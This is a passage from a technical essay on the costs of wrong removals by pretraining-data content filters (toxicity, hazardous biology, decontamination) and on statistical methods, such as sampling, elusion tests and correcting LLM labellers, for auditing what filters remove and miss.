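Evaluators therefore can't really tell the strong filter from the weak one by the trained models' scores, even though the strong filter removed nearly twice as many documents in the last phase of training. Anyone choosing between them on these scores would have little reason to pick the more careful one.

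A filter's results also depend on how the developer uses it. When Rathi and Radford waited until 40% of the way through training to start filtering, the same classifier became about ten times less effective by their measure of lost computation. Someone who saw only the final model might blame the classifier for the effect of starting late.

The models in these experiments are small, which limits what they can show about the target ability. A filter that keeps a weak model from learning something might not keep a strong one from learning it. Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized, and even without a filter it scored just 8.7 points above guessing on the weapons questions. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 43% on the harder biology questions, compared with 58% for OLMo-2 7B and 65% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, two open models of similar size trained on far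 more text.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging. They warn that this trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Mohri and colleagues found that a ranking of datasets can change completely with more computation, but they studied quality filters, so this is only indirect evidence about hazardous knowledge.

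Even a large, repeated experiment would give one result for millions of removals. If biology scores fell, the developer would know that the filter as a whole had caused it, but not whether the cause was the loss of a few hundred good textbooks or of many news articles. To find out, the developer could restore one kind of text and train again. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that most of the StackExchange posts they removed were errors, and they could have tested whether that mattered by repeating the last phase of training with the posts restored. A full training run took about 15,600 hours of processor time, and the last phase is an eleventh of that, or roughly 1,400 hours. Testing each of the six sources they examined would take about 8,500 hours. Restoring one small source would probably change the scores by less than they vary between runs, so the team would need several runs for each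 source to see any effect.

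## What do wrong removals cost?

A wrong removal does a model little harm if other pages contain the same information, and most web pages have many near-substitutes. The harm is greater when the lost text belongs to a subject or language with few pages, or when a filter wrongly removes every page of one kind. The evidence is hard to interpret because most experiments measure the effect of a whole filter, and some of that effect would remain even if the filter made no mistakes.

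### The argument from plentiful data

One argument for tolerating wrong removals is that plenty of text remains. The Olmo 3 team had 9.7 billion documents left after basic cleaning and deduplication, so a content filter that wrongly dropped one in twenty would still leave more than nine billion. A developer who needs a fixed amount of text can replace the lost pages from the same pool. O'Brien and colleagues did roughly this, and their general test scores hardly changed.

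Wrong removals are easier to repair than misses. When OpenAI filtered the training images for its image generator DALL·E 2, it chose thresholds to try to catch all the violent and sexual images and accepted that it would lose many harmless ones. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) explains that OpenAI could always teach the model something new later by training it on more data, but making a model forget is much harder.

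Work on language models supports the claim about forgetting. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further training on non-toxic text made models less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but the right prompt could still bring it out. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of an unwanted subject. They trained the models on medical text to see how quickly the knowledge came back. Among their largest models, undoing RMU took a thirteenth as much text as undoing the filter that blanked out medical tokens, and about two-thirds as much as undoing the filter that removed whole documents.

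Rathi and Radford also think a developer could train harmless uses of a filtered subject back into a model fairly cheaply. But developers can restore only what they know is missing, and one who has never looked at the removed text would not know to restore the pages on sexual health that the filter took out.

### What a model loses when the filter is right

Some costs come from removing text that the filter was meant to remove. For example, websites use language models to detect abuse, and a model that has read very little abuse may be worse at recognising it.

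In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested how toxicity filtering affects models of 1.5 billion parameters. They started from a version of C4 without its word blocklist, scored the documents with Perspective API and trained a model on what remained at each of several thresholds. They also tried the blocklist, and an "inverse" filter that removed only the least toxic text. The table gives the percentage change from the unfiltered model. These differences remained even though the researchers trained each model further on the detection and question-answering tasks before testing it.

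| Text removed from C4 | Data kept | Toxicity detection | Toxic output | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |
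| Any word on C4's blocklist | 79% | −1.8 | −25.6 | not listed |

The strictest filter halved the model's toxic output but also lowered its toxicity detection score by about 5%. Most of that drop came from DynaHate, a set of deliberately difficult examples. The score on DynaHate's fourth round dropped from 84.2 to 75.6, while the scores on two other test sets dropped by less than two points. The model trained on data from which the least toxic text had been removed was the best at detecting toxicity and the most likely to produce it.

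Longpre and colleagues say that the losses in question answering may be due to the smaller dataset. That can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that removed 54% of the same corpus raised the average by 0.7%. The toxicity filter may have removed unusually useful text. Documents with high toxicity scores were about 2.5 times as long as the average document in C4, and they scored higher on a quality classifier than documents with low toxicity scores.

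Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, roughly 20 billion tokens, plus posts from the notoriously abusive forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the mix. They then "steered" each model by shifting its internal activations away from toxicity while it wrote. The table compares the model trained without 4chan posts with the one trained on 10% 4chan posts. The toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, are for text the models wrote in response to two sets of prompts. Loss is the average error in predicting the next token of ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

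| Model | Steering | Toxicity (ToxiGen) | Toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly less toxic than the clean model, at almost the same loss. Its advantage was less consistent with stronger steering. In the last two rows, where the losses are similar, the 4chan model did far better on one set of prompts and slightly worse on the other. The benefit peaked at around 10%, and without steering the clean model was safer.

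Li and colleagues argue that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to represent it separately from other things, and that steering then has fewer side effects. Simple classifiers reading the models' activations did detect toxicity better in a model trained with 4chan posts, but only by about one percentage point on average. The effect also depended on the correction method. DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, reduced toxicity much further in the 10% model than in the clean one (27.5 against 38.9 on ToxiGen). Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers gave nearly the same result for both.

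Almost any toxicity filter would classify most of those 4chan posts as target content, so this is a drawback of correct removal. It also weakens the argument about forgetting, at least for toxic language. A developer who plans to correct the model afterwards may find it easier to do so if the filter missed some abuse.

Strict filtering may also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests after further training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5, then trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on all of it and another only on text that scored 0. Both then received safety training, followed by training on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. Harmful requests then succeeded 38.8% of the time against the model trained on all the text and 43.8% against the filtered one. Their averages on nine standard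 benchmarks were 42.8% and 42.7%, so a developer who checked only those would have missed this difference.

The researchers think the filtered model had never learned to deal with unsafe material. They may be right, but their filter also wrongly removed a lot of safe text. It used the higher of two classifiers' scores so that it would miss as little unsafe text as possible, which made it over-flag safe text. One language model they tested as a scorer gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. The five-point difference could therefore come from removing unsafe text or from removing safe text.

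Rewriting the text worked better than dropping it. Maini and colleagues had a language model turn pages that scored 1 to 3 into explanations with more context, and the success rate of harmful requests fell to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals and moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. The model rewrote one page, a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, as a conversation between a parent and a child. Removing that page would have been correct by the filter's definition, but a history teacher would still consider its removal a loss.

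Filters that remove knowledge may not have the same problem. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. But the model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford attribute the token-filtered model's result to its only having to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. A toxicity filter doesn't create that contrast, because abusive sentences mostly use words that also appear in the text the filter keeps.

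### Isolating the wrong removals

Longpre and colleagues define "toxic" as whatever Perspective scored highly, so their results can't separate the effects of correct and wrong removals. An older experiment comes closer to isolating wrong removals because its filters were so strict. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing every document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The scores are meant to be probabilities that a text is toxic, and only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more. By these scores, about 96% of the documents removed at the 0.2 threshold, and over 99% at 0.05, were more likely harmless than toxic. Perspective was trained on online comments, so its probabilities may be inaccurate for web pages, but the great majority of these removals must have been wrong.

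| Threshold | Documents kept | Loss on the least toxic text | Loss on the most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

These results are probably the best evidence for the argument from plentiful data. Welbl and colleagues removed 43% of the documents, nearly all of them harmless, and the model's loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.02. But when they removed 78%, the model predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered one a third of its size, and its score on the reading test LAMBADA fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the damage came from the narrower choice of text, not a shorter training run.

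The increase in loss varied by group. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. The loss also rose more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and it rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It rose more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. Some of the tweets may be abusive, but the Wikipedia sentences are hardly the kind of text the filter was meant to remove, so the extra loss on them is almost certainly due to wrong removals.

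Toxicity scores can make such losses look like progress. Of the high-scoring text the most heavily filtered model produced, 30.2% contained the word "gay", and human raters judged most of the highest-scoring text to be non-toxic. If a classifier misclassifies harmless text about gay people as abuse, a filter built on it will remove that text. The trained model will then write about gay people less often, and the same classifier will score it as less toxic. Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter and to score, which may bias the comparison with the blocklist in favor of their Perspective filters.

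Loss has a blind spot of its own. Welbl and colleagues proved a limit for filters that screen a model's output. If the filter lets any given text through with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens can rise by at most

$$\frac{-\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

Suppose such a filter blocks 99% of the texts that mention an actress. Users then see almost none of these texts, but the loss on a text of 100 tokens rises by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046. The proof doesn't cover filters on training data, but Welbl and colleagues expect a similar problem there. A large gap in loss between groups is therefore good evidence of harm, but a small gap is only weak evidence that there is none.

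People often cite a second paper from the same year for the same conclusion, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021). It tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One continues training the finished model on non-toxic comments, two change its word choices as it generates text, and the last generates ten answers and returns the least toxic. None of them filters pretraining data, but the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) describes the result as an effect of detoxifying the training dataset.

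Xu and colleagues found large effects on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. One of the word-choice methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. They attribute this to the labelled comments behind all four methods, in which African American English and mentions of minorities are too often labelled toxic. A data filter trained on the same labels would make the same mistakes, but these perplexity figures don't apply to data filters.

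Welbl and colleagues also found that models trained on filtered data are worse at detecting toxicity. Longpre and colleagues later confirmed this but did not test dialects.

### How OpenAI corrected a skewed dataset

The filters for DALL·E 2 removed about 5% of a dataset of several hundred million captioned images, and OpenAI acknowledges that most of the removed images did not break its content policy. The company also trained two copies of an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered data produced more images of men than of women, while the one trained on filtered data produced almost only images of men.

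OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering, which took a few minutes. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, there would be 86 captions with "woman" for every 94 with "man" afterward.

OpenAI suggests two causes. The original dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, in which case some of the gap came from correct removals. The classifiers may also have been biased, which would mean wrong removals. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for a later model, again mentions both possibilities. OpenAI did not measure how much each contributed, but the 5% included so many wrong removals that classifier bias could have contributed a lot.

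The correction works whichever cause is to blame. OpenAI trained a small classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave each remaining image the weight

$$\text{weight} = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})}$$

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so it counts four times as much in training. The classifier was deliberately weak so that it would detect only the broad kinds of image that the filter had made less common. A strong one might have learned to reproduce the filter itself. With the weights applied, the frequencies of both "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values.

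Reweighting takes little compute and needs no labels, but the developer must have kept the unfiltered data for comparison. It also acts only on the images that remain. If a filter has removed nine-tenths of a category, the model will train repeatedly on the remaining tenth, and if the filter has removed the whole category, reweighting cannot restore it.

### When the cost is large

Suppose a filter wrongly removes 5% of harmless pages at random. A fact that appears on three pages has a 0.05³, or one in 8,000, chance of disappearing from the corpus. Even a fact on a single page has a 95% chance of surviving, and a model might not have learned it from one page anyway. Random errors therefore do little harm as long as there aren't too many.

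When errors follow a pattern, further copies of a fact no longer protect it. A blocklist that removes the health department's page on where to get tested because of a listed word also removes every other page that gives the same advice using that word. The cost rule for thresholds can't reflect this, since losing the last page on a subject does far more harm than losing one of a thousand.

Other text can also replace some sources more easily than others. Longpre and colleagues trained models on the Pile, a corpus of text from 22 sources, leaving out one kind of text at a time. Dropping academic papers removed 13% of the data and left the average question-answering score about the same (+0.2%). Dropping books removed only 7% of the data but lowered the score by 2.7%. Books also had some of the highest toxicity scores in the corpus, so a strict toxicity filter could easily do the most damage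 by removing text from books.

Another of these models was trained without PubMed, a large collection of biomedical articles, which removed most of the text on that subject. Its average score fell by 1.2%, but its scores on biomedical questions fell by 5.8%. A filter for biological weapons that wrongly removed much of ordinary biomedicine might well produce the same pattern.

Scarcity matters most for small languages and dialects. Nearly all the text experiments here used English, which has more replacement text than any other language. Longpre and colleagues point out that finding enough good text in other languages can be very difficult. A wrong-removal rate that does little harm to an English corpus could remove a large part of everything written online in a smaller language, and filters are often less accurate in those languages too.

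Even within English, a filter can cause a serious loss that barely affects the totals. C4's blocklist removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English. Judging by the number that remained, it removed about 185,000 of these documents, which is less than 0.05% of the corpus and far too few to change a general benchmark score.

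## How can removed text be examined at the scale of a web corpus?

Nobody can read billions of documents, but a developer can find out how often a filter's removals are wrong by reading a few hundred, as long as they come from a random sample. If reviewers judge 300 of 400 randomly chosen removals to be wrong, then about 75% of all the removals are wrong, plus or minus about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence:

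$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{400}} \approx 0.042$$

The margin of error is practically the same for 100,000 removed documents as for ten billion, because the formula doesn't include the size of the removed set. Reviewers would have to read four times as many documents to halve it. Reading 400 documents at two minutes each takes about 13 hours, so reviewers can measure precision, which would be 25% here, even for a web corpus. Estimating how much the filter missed takes far more work.

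### Logging each removal

A developer can sample the removed documents only if someone has saved them. By default, each filter in Hugging Face's *DataTrove*, an open-source library for processing web text, discards the documents it rejects, but a setting called the exclusion writer saves them to disk. NVIDIA's NeMo Curator, a similar tool, can store each document's score with the document during filtering.

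A useful log records the document's identifier, the filter that removed it, the filter's version, and the score and threshold at the time. A blocklist doesn't assign scores, so the log should record which words matched. If storage is a problem, the developer can save a random fraction of the removed documents. The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used flagged about 34.5 million pretraining documents, and saving one in 10,000 would have left about 3,450 to study.

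The number of removals logged for each filter depends on the order in which the filters run. Suppose a blocklist flags 100 documents and a toxicity classifier flags 80, including 50 that the blocklist also flags. Together the filters remove 130 documents in either order. If the blocklist runs first, the log shows 100 removals for the blocklist and 30 for the classifier. If the classifier runs first, the log shows 80 for the classifier and 50 for the blocklist. Dropping the blocklist would bring back only 50 documents, even if it ran first and the log shows 100 removals for it.

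A team can solve this by running every filter on the same random sample of documents before removing any of them. *Dolma* compared its filters this way on 87 million documents and found little overlap. The order of the filters therefore probably made little difference to the totals, although the filters for hate and for personal information flagged some of the same documents. A team that only wants to attribute removals to the correct filters could use a much smaller sample.

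### Drawing the sample and hiding the scores

Each removed document should have the same chance of selection, or at least a known one. The first 400 documents in a single file could all come from a handful of websites, which would make the margin of error invalid.

Reviewers should not see the filter's score, because someone who knows that a classifier gave a page 0.97 is more likely to agree that it is harmful. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) compares reviewers who know the earlier decision to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people who knew the answer, and warns that there is no limit to the error such reviewers can introduce. The developer should also mix in some retained documents, so that reviewers cannot assume the filter removed everything they are shown.

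With a labelled sample of the documents their weak filter removed and a score for each one, O'Brien and colleagues could have estimated precision at a threshold of 0.5, or at any other threshold above the one they used, without labelling more documents.

A developer who uses the sample to choose a threshold needs a new sample to measure the result. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows why with an example from document search. A team wants to find half of the relevant documents in a large collection. It labels ten relevant documents in advance and stops searching as soon as it has found five of them. On average, the team will have found only about 45% of the relevant documents in the collection, because it stops the first time the sample shows 50%. A developer who raises a threshold until a sample shows 90% precision will, on average, overestimate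 precision for the same reason.

### Estimating misses

To estimate recall, reviewers have to read retained documents as well as removed ones, because all the target content that a filter missed is in the retained set. Two filters could remove the same kinds of document with the same precision, even if one caught nearly all the target content and the other caught only a tenth.

Misses may be so rare that a sample contains none, but that doesn't mean there are none. If a share $p$ of the retained set is target content, the chance that $n$ random documents include no target content is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with finding nothing, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

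$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers read a sample of 3,000 retained documents and find no target content, the statistical rule of three says that the share of retained documents with target content could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used let through about 375 million pretraining documents, so about 375,000 of them could still contain target content after such a review.

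How good that result is depends on how much target content the filter removed. Applying the earlier estimate of 11.4% precision to the 34.5 million flagged documents gives about 3.9 million correct removals. With up to 375,000 misses, recall would be at least 91%. To show that recall was at least 99%, reviewers would need to read about 28,000 retained documents without finding a miss, which would take more than 900 hours at two minutes each. If the filter had correctly removed only 100,000 documents, the same sample of 3,000 with no misses would be compatible with recall as low as 21%.

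Sampling by score band reduces this work. Misses are usually more common just below the threshold, so reviewers can read a larger share of the documents there and weight the results to match the whole set. In the invented example below, a retained set of one million documents has two bands.

| Score band | Documents | Share that is target content | Misses | Documents read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 4% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
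| Lower | 950,000 | 0.02% | 190 | 1,000 |

Each document that reviewers read in the upper band represents 50, and each one in the lower band represents 950. The estimate of total misses is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 7,900 documents, so sampling by band reduces the labelling by about three-quarters.

The lower band still needs careful sampling. Reviewers will probably find no misses in their sample of 1,000 documents from this band, but by the rule of three the band could still contain as many as 2,850 misses. A classifier gives low scores to the kinds of target content it fails to recognise, so a developer who reads only documents near the threshold will not find them.

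In a two-stage filter, most retained documents have no score because the classifier runs only on documents flagged by the blocklist. The developer can run the classifier on a random million of the unscored documents and sort those into score bands. The developer can also group documents by source, topic or language and sample each group separately. If sexual health pages make up 1% of the removed set, a simple random sample of 400 will contain about four of them, too few to tell whether the filter is removing them wrongly.

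### How lawyers check the documents they discard

US courts have already dealt with the objection that there are too many documents to check. Each side in a lawsuit must give the other the relevant documents it holds. Large companies find them by searching millions of files with keywords or a classifier, and the other side may worry that the search missed some.

In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.* (2018), a case about the price of a drug for infant seizures, both sides agreed to search documents by keyword but disagreed about whether to check the documents that the search did not match. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of these documents, called the "null set". Lawyers call this check an elusion test, because it estimates elusion, the share of the null set that is relevant. Mallinckrodt objected that the test would be expensive and burdensome. The judge said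 the company had provided no evidence of this, and ordered a sample large enough for a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. Mallinckrodt would have to hand over any relevant documents in the sample, and the two sides would then discuss whether to change the search terms.

That 2-point margin requires a sample of 2,399 documents, a number that became an "odd fixation" among lawyers, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021). Grossman and Cormack point out that the margin for recall is several times larger. In their view, a sample of this size can reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

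A developer can run an elusion test in two ways, because a content filter removes the documents it matches, whereas a lawyer's search keeps them. The developer can sample the retained documents to look for target content that the filter missed, or the removed documents to look for useful text that it threw away. In the second case, the elusion in the opening example would be 75%.

Low elusion can be as misleading as high accuracy. A filter that removed nothing from a corpus with 0.5% target content would have an elusion of only 0.5%. An excellent filter could have the same elusion on a corpus that started with much more target content.

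US magistrate judge Jeffrey Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, set out a fuller procedure that avoids this problem. When a company used software to exclude documents from human review, it had to draw 500 documents from those it had identified as relevant, 500 from those its reviewers had rejected and 2,000 from those the software had excluded. An expert then labelled all 3,000, mixed together, without knowing which group each came from or how anyone had labelled it before.

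The procedure suits a two-stage filter because such a filter also divides the corpus into three parts. The table shows the procedure applied to an invented corpus of ten million documents.

| Part of the corpus | Documents | Sample | Target content in sample | Estimated target content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 400,000 | 500 | 100 | 80,000 |
| Flagged by the blocklist but cleared by the classifier | 400,000 | 500 | 5 | 4,000 |
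| Never flagged | 9,200,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 4,600 |

Estimated recall is 80,000 out of 88,600, or 90%. But the last row's estimate is based on finding only one document in 2,000, which is compatible with anywhere from about 100 to 25,600 misses in that row. Because of that uncertainty alone, recall could be anywhere from 73% to 95%, which is the kind of coarse estimate that Grossman and Cormack describe.

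Sampling all three parts still gives a much better estimate than sampling only one. A developer who read only the never-flagged documents and assumed every removal was correct would estimate recall at 98.9%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for legal professionals, also warns against reviewing an elusion sample alone.

The labels also show which stage causes the misses. Grossman and Cormack note that when a document has to pass through several searches in a row, the recall of the whole process is the product of the recall at each step. With rates of 70%, 80% and 75%, it is only 42%. A filter that removes a document only when both stages flag it loses recall in the same way, so high recall for the classifier alone reveals little about the whole filter.

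Under Gilbert's order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review, but the parties must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important or merely repeat what they already have. That recall would be far too low for filtering hazardous knowledge, but developers could usefully adopt the second rule, since a missed laboratory protocol matters more than a missed news story about the same virus.

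### Using language models as labellers

A language model can label 100,000 removed documents in the time that people need for a few hundred, but it makes systematic mistakes, and labelling more documents doesn't make those mistakes smaller. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to correct them. People label a small random sample, the model labels both that sample and a much larger one, and the difference between the two sets of labels on the small sample provides the correction:

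$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{model's rate (large sample)} - \big[\text{model's rate} - \text{human rate}\big]_{\text{small sample}}$$

Suppose a model labels 100,000 removed documents and marks 65% of them as wrongly removed. People also label 400 of these documents and mark 75% as wrongly removed, while the model marks 66% of the same 400. The model's figure is therefore about 9 points too low, and the corrected rate is 65 + 9 = 74%.

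The model's labels also narrow the margin of error. If the model and the people disagreed on 44 of the 400 documents, the margin would be about 3.1 points, compared with 4.2 from the human labels alone. Getting 3.1 points without the model would take about 730 human labels instead of 400. Human reviewers are still needed, because the margin now depends mainly on how often the model and the people disagree, and labelling another million documents by model would barely change it.

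A bad model labeller can make the estimate worse. With the same 9-point bias but 120 disagreements, the margin would be 5.3 points, so the developer would do better to use the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the model's labels according to how good they are. A weight of zero leaves only the human labels, and a weight of one gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased at any fixed weight, even if the model is biased, and that with a suitable weight it is at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone.

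An older correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language models, uses two error rates. In this example, people found 300 wrong removals and the model recognised 260 of them, so its sensitivity is 86.7%. The model also recognised 96 of the 100 correct removals, so its specificity is 96%. The corrected rate is

$$\frac{\text{model's rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.65 + 0.96 - 1}{0.867 + 0.96 - 1} \approx 74\%$$

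The two methods agree here. The second becomes unstable when the labeller is little better than guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Angelopoulos and colleagues allow the model to have any level of accuracy but require it to be independent of the human labels used to check it. If the developer trained the model on those 400 documents, it will agree with people more often on them than on the rest of the removed set, and the correction will be too small.

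A model that helped to build a filter can't check it independently. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, used Llama 3.3 70B to build their blocklist, their classifier and their test set. If Llama mislabels an economic report about COVID-19 as dangerous biology, the classifier is trained to remove such reports, and Llama's labels then mark those removals as correct. These errors make a filter look more precise than it is, so the blocklist's true precision on web pages could be lower than the 11.4% that Llama's labels imply.

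Using another company's model as the labeller would help, but different models may make some of the same mistakes. Human labels on a random sample are safer because they reveal errors that the filter and the labeller share. With enough human labels, the developer could even use Llama as the labeller and correct its answers.

### A study of another kind of filter

*What Should We Remove?* (Xin, October 2026) compares eight filtering rules for decontamination, which means removing training examples that duplicate questions from the tests later used to evaluate a model. Decontamination doesn't target harmful text, but it also requires deciding what to remove from a dataset too large to read. The study covers 16 collections of mathematics problems, with 1.67 million items in total, and each rule removes items that resemble a test question.

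Two reviewers each labelled 594 pairs of a training problem and a test question, using six possible labels, including "uncertain". They did not see the similarity scores, the rules' decisions, the name of the collection or each other's answers. They agreed on 89.4% of the pairs, and a further independent review settled the rest.

Before anyone labelled a pair, Xin decided that the filter would use the lowest of five similarity thresholds at which at least 90% of the flagged pairs were real duplicates, counting every uncertain pair as an error. The best threshold reached only 21%. Xin reported the failure and kept the 90% target.

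Another rule used a language model to judge doubtful matches. On the pairs set aside for choosing thresholds, its precision was 95% when uncertain pairs were excluded and 81% when they were all counted as errors. A developer who made reviewers answer yes or no would have had only one number to publish.

Xin also checked whether each removal was a mistake overall. A training problem can resemble one test question by coincidence and copy another, so one false match doesn't prove that the removal was wrong. The reviewers examined every match for 80 training problems, five from each collection. They counted a removal as false only if every match was false, and as unresolved if no match was confirmed but at least one was uncertain. Reviewers of content filters should likewise judge the whole page as well as the logged reason for its removal, because a page that a blocklist removed for the word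 "sex" may also contain abuse that a toxicity classifier would have caught.

| Similarity threshold | Sampled items removed | Confirmed false | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 59 | 52 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 25 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

At the lowest threshold, 52 of the 59 removals, or 88%, were confirmed mistakes. Xin stresses that this is not an estimate for all 16,067 items that the threshold would remove. The sample took five items from every collection, so a small collection influenced the raw count as much as a large one. To estimate the rate for the whole removed set, a developer would need to weight the results and read more items.

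The rule that used a language model removed six of the 80 items, with no confirmed mistakes and one unresolved case. Even if all six removals were correct, that result in a random sample would be compatible with an error rate of up to 39%. Xin also warns that the result doesn't show that the rule is free of risk.

### Text and images that reviewers can't freely examine

In many countries it is a crime to possess images of child sexual abuse, even for research, so a developer can't save what the filter removed and hand it to reviewers. The developer can compare digital fingerprints of the files with lists kept by authorised child-protection organisations, and report how many matched. This shows how often the filter caught images already on a list, but not how many new images it missed or how many harmless family photographs it removed. An organisation with the legal authority to view the images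 could check a random sample and return only the counts.

Hazardous text is usually legal to read, but collecting and publishing it is dangerous. Developers could restrict access to a removed set, as researchers already do with the biology papers used for O'Brien and colleagues' filter. A few approved reviewers could label a sample on a secure computer, and the developer could publish the filter's precision for each source and score band. Readers would learn how often the filter removed harmless text, and roughly where, without seeing the hazardous text.

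To make the labels easier to trust, the developer could give an outside team restricted access to label a random part of the sample, then publish how often the team's labels matched its own. The developer could also publish the text of many wrong removals, since a document that a hazard filter removed by mistake is usually harmless. It should have each one checked twice first, because a document that reviewers wrongly judged harmless would be the worst one to release.

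Reading abuse or looking at violent images for hours can harm reviewers. Sampling limits their exposure to a few hundred documents, and score bands can reduce it further. If nearly everything in the highest band is target content, a small sample is enough to confirm that, and reviewers can spend most of their time on the doubtful cases, which are often milder. Developers can also blur images, shorten shifts and let reviewers skip anything they don't want to see.

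If reviewers skip the worst documents and the developer leaves these out of the count, the filter will look less precise than it is. The developer should record skipped documents as unresolved. For example, if reviewers judge that 300 of 400 documents were wrongly removed and 80 were correctly removed, and skip the other 20, then between 75% and 80% of the sample was wrongly removed. This range does not account for sampling error.

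## What would a finer-grained evaluation record?

A finer-grained evaluation would record which definition of harm the reviewers applied, why the filter removed each document, what could go wrong if a developer kept or dropped it, and whether the reviewers agreed. A single label, harmful or not, omits all of this. Two reviewers can give the same page opposite labels without either making a mistake, so an error rate based on these labels is hard to interpret.

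### Why one label is too coarse

Definitions of harm differ, even for hate speech. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test sentences for hate-speech classifiers, counts abuse as hate speech only if it targets a protected group, or a person for belonging to one. By this definition, "You are human garbage" is not hate speech. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current language models on these sentences. All four disagreed with HateCheck's labels on the same 26 sentences, 24 of which were abuse of individuals or of groups without protected status. A filter meant to remove any abuse would have been right to remove those 24.

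Whether words are harmful also depends on context. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) distinguishes using a hateful phrase from mentioning it, as a critic does when quoting it to object. Sometimes even the whole message isn't enough to judge by. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming from an adult stranger but harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise.

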